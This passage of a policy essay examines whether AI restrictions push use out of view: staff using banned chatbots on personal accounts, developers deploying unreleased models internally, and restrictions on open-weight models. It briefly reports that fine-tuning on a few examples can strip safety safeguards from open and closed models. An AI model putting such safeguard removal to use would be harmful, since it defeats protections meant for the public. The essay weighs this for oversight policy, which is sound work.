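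Surveys of employees would better show how many are involved, but some employees would not admit to breaking a rule. Bao and colleagues raise this problem with surveys of AI use in general, which is one reason they examined scientists' writing instead. An employer could compare anonymous answers with records of which websites office computers visit, although these records would miss use on personal phones.

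The survey also can't show that bans cause hidden use. If employees use personal accounts at a company with no restrictions, none of that use is prohibited. Once the company introduces a ban, the same use counts as a breach. Similarly, when a government lowers the threshold for reporting cash transactions, customers can start to appear in the reports without changing their behavior.

Suppose 300 employees use an AI tool that their company provides and can monitor, while another 100 use personal accounts that it cannot monitor. The company withdraws its tool and bans all other AI tools. A year later, 220 employees are using personal accounts. If nothing else changed, the ban moved 120 of the 300 monitored users to personal accounts, a displacement share of 40%. A survey taken only after the ban would find 220 hidden users but would not show which 100 had used personal accounts before it. If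 AI had also become more useful that year, some of the other 120 would have opened personal accounts even without the ban.

A convincing study would track AI use at companies that introduced bans and at similar companies that did not. It would also record whether staff had an approved alternative, because employees have little reason to risk using a personal account if their company pays for a chatbot that works as well as the blocked one. Someone who saves an hour a day with AI has a good reason to use it on their own phone if the company blocks every chatbot.

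ByteDance's engineers were using Claude against its maker's wishes, but their own company reportedly paid for it, so hidden use does not always mean defying an employer. Security managers at such a company might report no unauthorised use.

### Models that stay inside the developer

A developer can use a new model for its own programming and research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Researchers call this internal deployment. If legal duties begin only when the public gets access, a developer can postpone them by using the model only internally.

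*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules attach most duties to external release and require little disclosure about internal use. The paper also notes that when a public model misbehaves, customers and journalists notice and the company often fixes the problem, but outsiders don't see how a model behaves in internal use. The version staff use may also have different settings and more access to sensitive systems.

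*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes AI systems used inside the companies that develop them as the ones outside researchers understand least. It notes that other experts had already called this internal use a potential loophole in laws on the most advanced AI, but argues that some existing frameworks could in theory be read to cover it.

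Under current law, some duties can apply before a model is released. In the EU, a developer may have to notify the European Commission of a very large training run before the training ends, so officials may know that a model exists long before the public does. They would then know whom to question, but they can't determine what the developer uses the model for from the amount of compute used to train it.

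It is harder to show that rules on releasing models move their use inside the companies that develop them. Developers would use their best models internally under any law, because they need to test them and the models help them write code. If a company cancels a release and its staff carry on as before, public use stops and internal use stays the same, so no use has been displaced, although all the remaining use is now out of public view.

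A cancelled release causes displacement only if it increases internal use, which could happen if the developer gives its researchers chips it had reserved for customers. Suppose a developer sets aside 60,000 chips to serve a new model to customers and 40,000 to run it for its own researchers, and then a regulator blocks the release. If the developer gives 30,000 of the spare chips to its researchers to run the new model, the displacement share, measured in chips, is 50%. If it uses all 60,000 to serve an older model to customers, the share is zero, although outsiders would see the same cancelled release in both cases.

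The developer's records of how it allocated its chips before and after the decision would show whether use had moved elsewhere. Without them, researchers could measure the time between the end of a model's training and its release. If that interval grew after a law attached new duties to release, but only for the companies the law covered, the law would be a plausible cause. But a longer interval might also mean that developers were testing their models more carefully, which is what such a law is supposed to achieve.

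The number of people using a model is a poor guide to its risk. A public model might have millions of users who can each do little harm, while an internal one might have a thousand who can change the company's next model or its security systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that companies' choices about internal use shape the capabilities they later release. Keeping a model internal could therefore reduce misuse by the public but leave unchanged, or even increase, the chance of a serious mistake within the company.

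One remedy is to attach duties to the first substantial use of a model, whoever the user is. Delaying release would then give a developer no legal advantage. Inspectors would still need access to the company's internal records, since they could not test an unreleased model by buying a subscription.

### Would restricting open-weight models push use out of sight?

Gomes makes the most direct displacement argument about AI models. He argues that restricting open-weight models may reduce visibility more than it reduces risk if people have no well-governed alternative. In that case, many users would turn to unofficial channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or choose suppliers outside Western regulation.

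The argument is that if one country stops its developers from releasing small AI models, users elsewhere will still want them and can download others. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite American limits on its access to chips. Demand would persist because computing is unequally distributed. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. A government or business elsewhere cannot train a leading model, but it can download a small one and adapt it to a local language on ordinary servers.

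Gomes distinguishes three policies. The first restricts models without offering alternatives, which moves their use to places where nobody can audit it. The second restricts models but offers alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, so more use stays visible and mainly those who want to avoid oversight move elsewhere. The third, which he prefers, keeps models open and puts the checks in the chips that run them.

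His evidence for the first of these is mostly indirect. The chip smuggling he cites followed limits on hardware, and Gartner's survey was about public AI tools in general. He also points out that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software lets people run many models on a home computer. But this growth happened while open-weight models were freely available, so it shows how much use can escape monitoring even without a restriction.

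The main reply is that a developer cannot monitor or recall weights once people have copied them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because the model ran only on servers that it or its partners controlled. It could detect distillation because it received the prompts. If it had published the weights, a government order would have stopped new official downloads but left every existing copy working.

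Gomes accepts that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can do this in minutes. He argues that closed models have the same weakness, because researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove the safeguards of one of its models with ten examples, for less than $0.20. This is a fair point about the strength of the safeguards but less persuasive about visibility, because OpenAI could examine those ten examples and close the account, whereas nobody would see someone do the same to an open-weight model on a laptop.

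A restriction can make use more or less visible, depending on where people were running the models before it and where they go afterwards. The table uses invented figures for 100 users of an open-weight model. Some rent it from a cloud company that keeps records, and others run it on their own machines.

| | Use that someone records | Use on people's own machines | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 60 | 40 | 0 |
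| After, with a cheap official service open to all | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| After, with an expensive service or one closed to many countries | 20 | 70 | 10 |

The second row describes what Gomes expects from a restriction with good alternatives, where some hidden use becomes visible again. Without alternatives, he expects the pattern in the third row, where recorded use falls by 40 and unrecorded use rises by 30, a displacement share of 75%. Someone who already ran an American model at home and switches to a Chinese one does not affect visibility, because nobody was observing their use before.

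Falling prices could move users toward or away from official services. Gomes cites Stanford University figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. This makes running a model on a home computer a more realistic substitute for an official service, but it also makes the official service cheaper.

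Gomes's proposed checks on chips would also have gaps. New chips would contain tamper-resistant components that could keep a signed record of large training runs, but he acknowledges that older chips without them would stay in use for years. The record would cover only runs above a set amount of compute. Removing a model's safeguards would fall below that threshold, which is the same gap he criticises in EU law. His proposal to tie each copy of a very capable model to a particular approved machine would help more, though it would do little about the small models that already run on laptops.

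To help decide between Gomes and his critics, researchers could study what users do when a developer that has published its models' weights keeps its next model closed. They could survey the same users before and after the change, and check the answers against cloud companies' records and downloads of rival models. If most users moved to the developer's official service, restriction would look better than Gomes fears. If most left a cloud service that had kept records and downloaded a foreign model, he would be right that restriction makes use less visible.

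A second question is which models people use to cause harm. A count of known cases would be biased, because a company with logs can report misuse of its own model, while misuse of a downloaded model may leave no record. Investigators could reduce this bias by starting with the harm, for example a random sample of fraud cases, and tracing the software used in each. If open-weight models were rarely involved, moving more people onto them would matter less. If they were often involved, investigators would also need to find out whether offenders switched to them after a company closed their accounts or had used them all along.
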